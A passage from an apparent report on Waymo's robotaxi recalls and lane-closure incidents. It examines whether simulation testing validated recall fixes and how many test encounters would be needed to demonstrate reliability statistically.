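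Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, reports from a later recall filing that at least eight more incidents occurred between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo updated its software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. Three more cars entered closed lanes on 9 November, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. The two recalls cover all 4,488 vehicles, and one still had no final remedy at the end of November.

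The first incursions tell us little about the simulations that preceded them. Waymo may have simulated too few closures, made the cones easier to recognise than real ones, or never run the combination of hazards that caused the ADS to fail. The simulator may also have been accurate, but the test too small to find the failure. If the ADS entered one closure in 10,000, a test with 1,000 realistic closures would have about a 90% chance of finding no failure.

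The later ones are more informative because, by June, the engineers knew what kind of failure to look for and had examples to reproduce. Whatever checks they made before resuming freeway driving still did not establish that the cars would reliably stay out of closed lanes. It is unclear whether those checks relied on simulation, track tests or road driving.

### Whether recall fixes passed a simulation first

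Simulation should be well suited to checking a recall fix. Engineers can confirm that the old software fails in a reconstructed incident, run the new software in the same scenario and many variations, and check that it performs no worse in other scenarios. Four of Waymo's recall reports do not document such a test.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a fault in Waymo's cars, which stopped for school buses but sometimes set off again while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. The automated driving system had a feature to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The feature did not cause this problem until August 2025, when a software release changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the system sometimes classified the car as blocking the bus. Waymo installed a correction in November "following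 successful validation", but the report does not describe the validation.

This fault shows why developers need to rerun old scenarios after every change. The feature and the new prediction method could have caused it in combination even if each worked correctly by itself. A simulated school bus could have exposed the problem before release if its movements triggered the mistaken prediction and the pass criterion required the car to stay stopped. The car would have passed a test that checked only for collisions, since none occurred.

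NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), on collisions with gates and chains, states that new software made such collisions significantly less likely but does not explain how Waymo established this. The construction-zone report of July 2026 lists the software changes but gives no test results. Waymo may well have simulated all these fixes, but the public cannot tell from the reports.

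Developers can also respond by restricting where and when the cars drive. After a car entered a flooded road in April 2026, Waymo excluded times and places with a higher risk of flooding while it worked on a permanent fix, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The November freeway suspension is another such restriction. Restrictions require less evidence about the driving software because the car no longer has to handle the situation, but the developer must know in advance where the danger is.

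To return to California's freeways, Waymo has to satisfy the DMV that its cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars wrongly enter fewer than one closure in 1,000, Waymo would need them to encounter about 3,000 independent closures without wrongly entering any. Simulation could produce that many quickly, but Waymo would first have to show that the ADS misreads simulated cones, signs and police cars as often as real ones.
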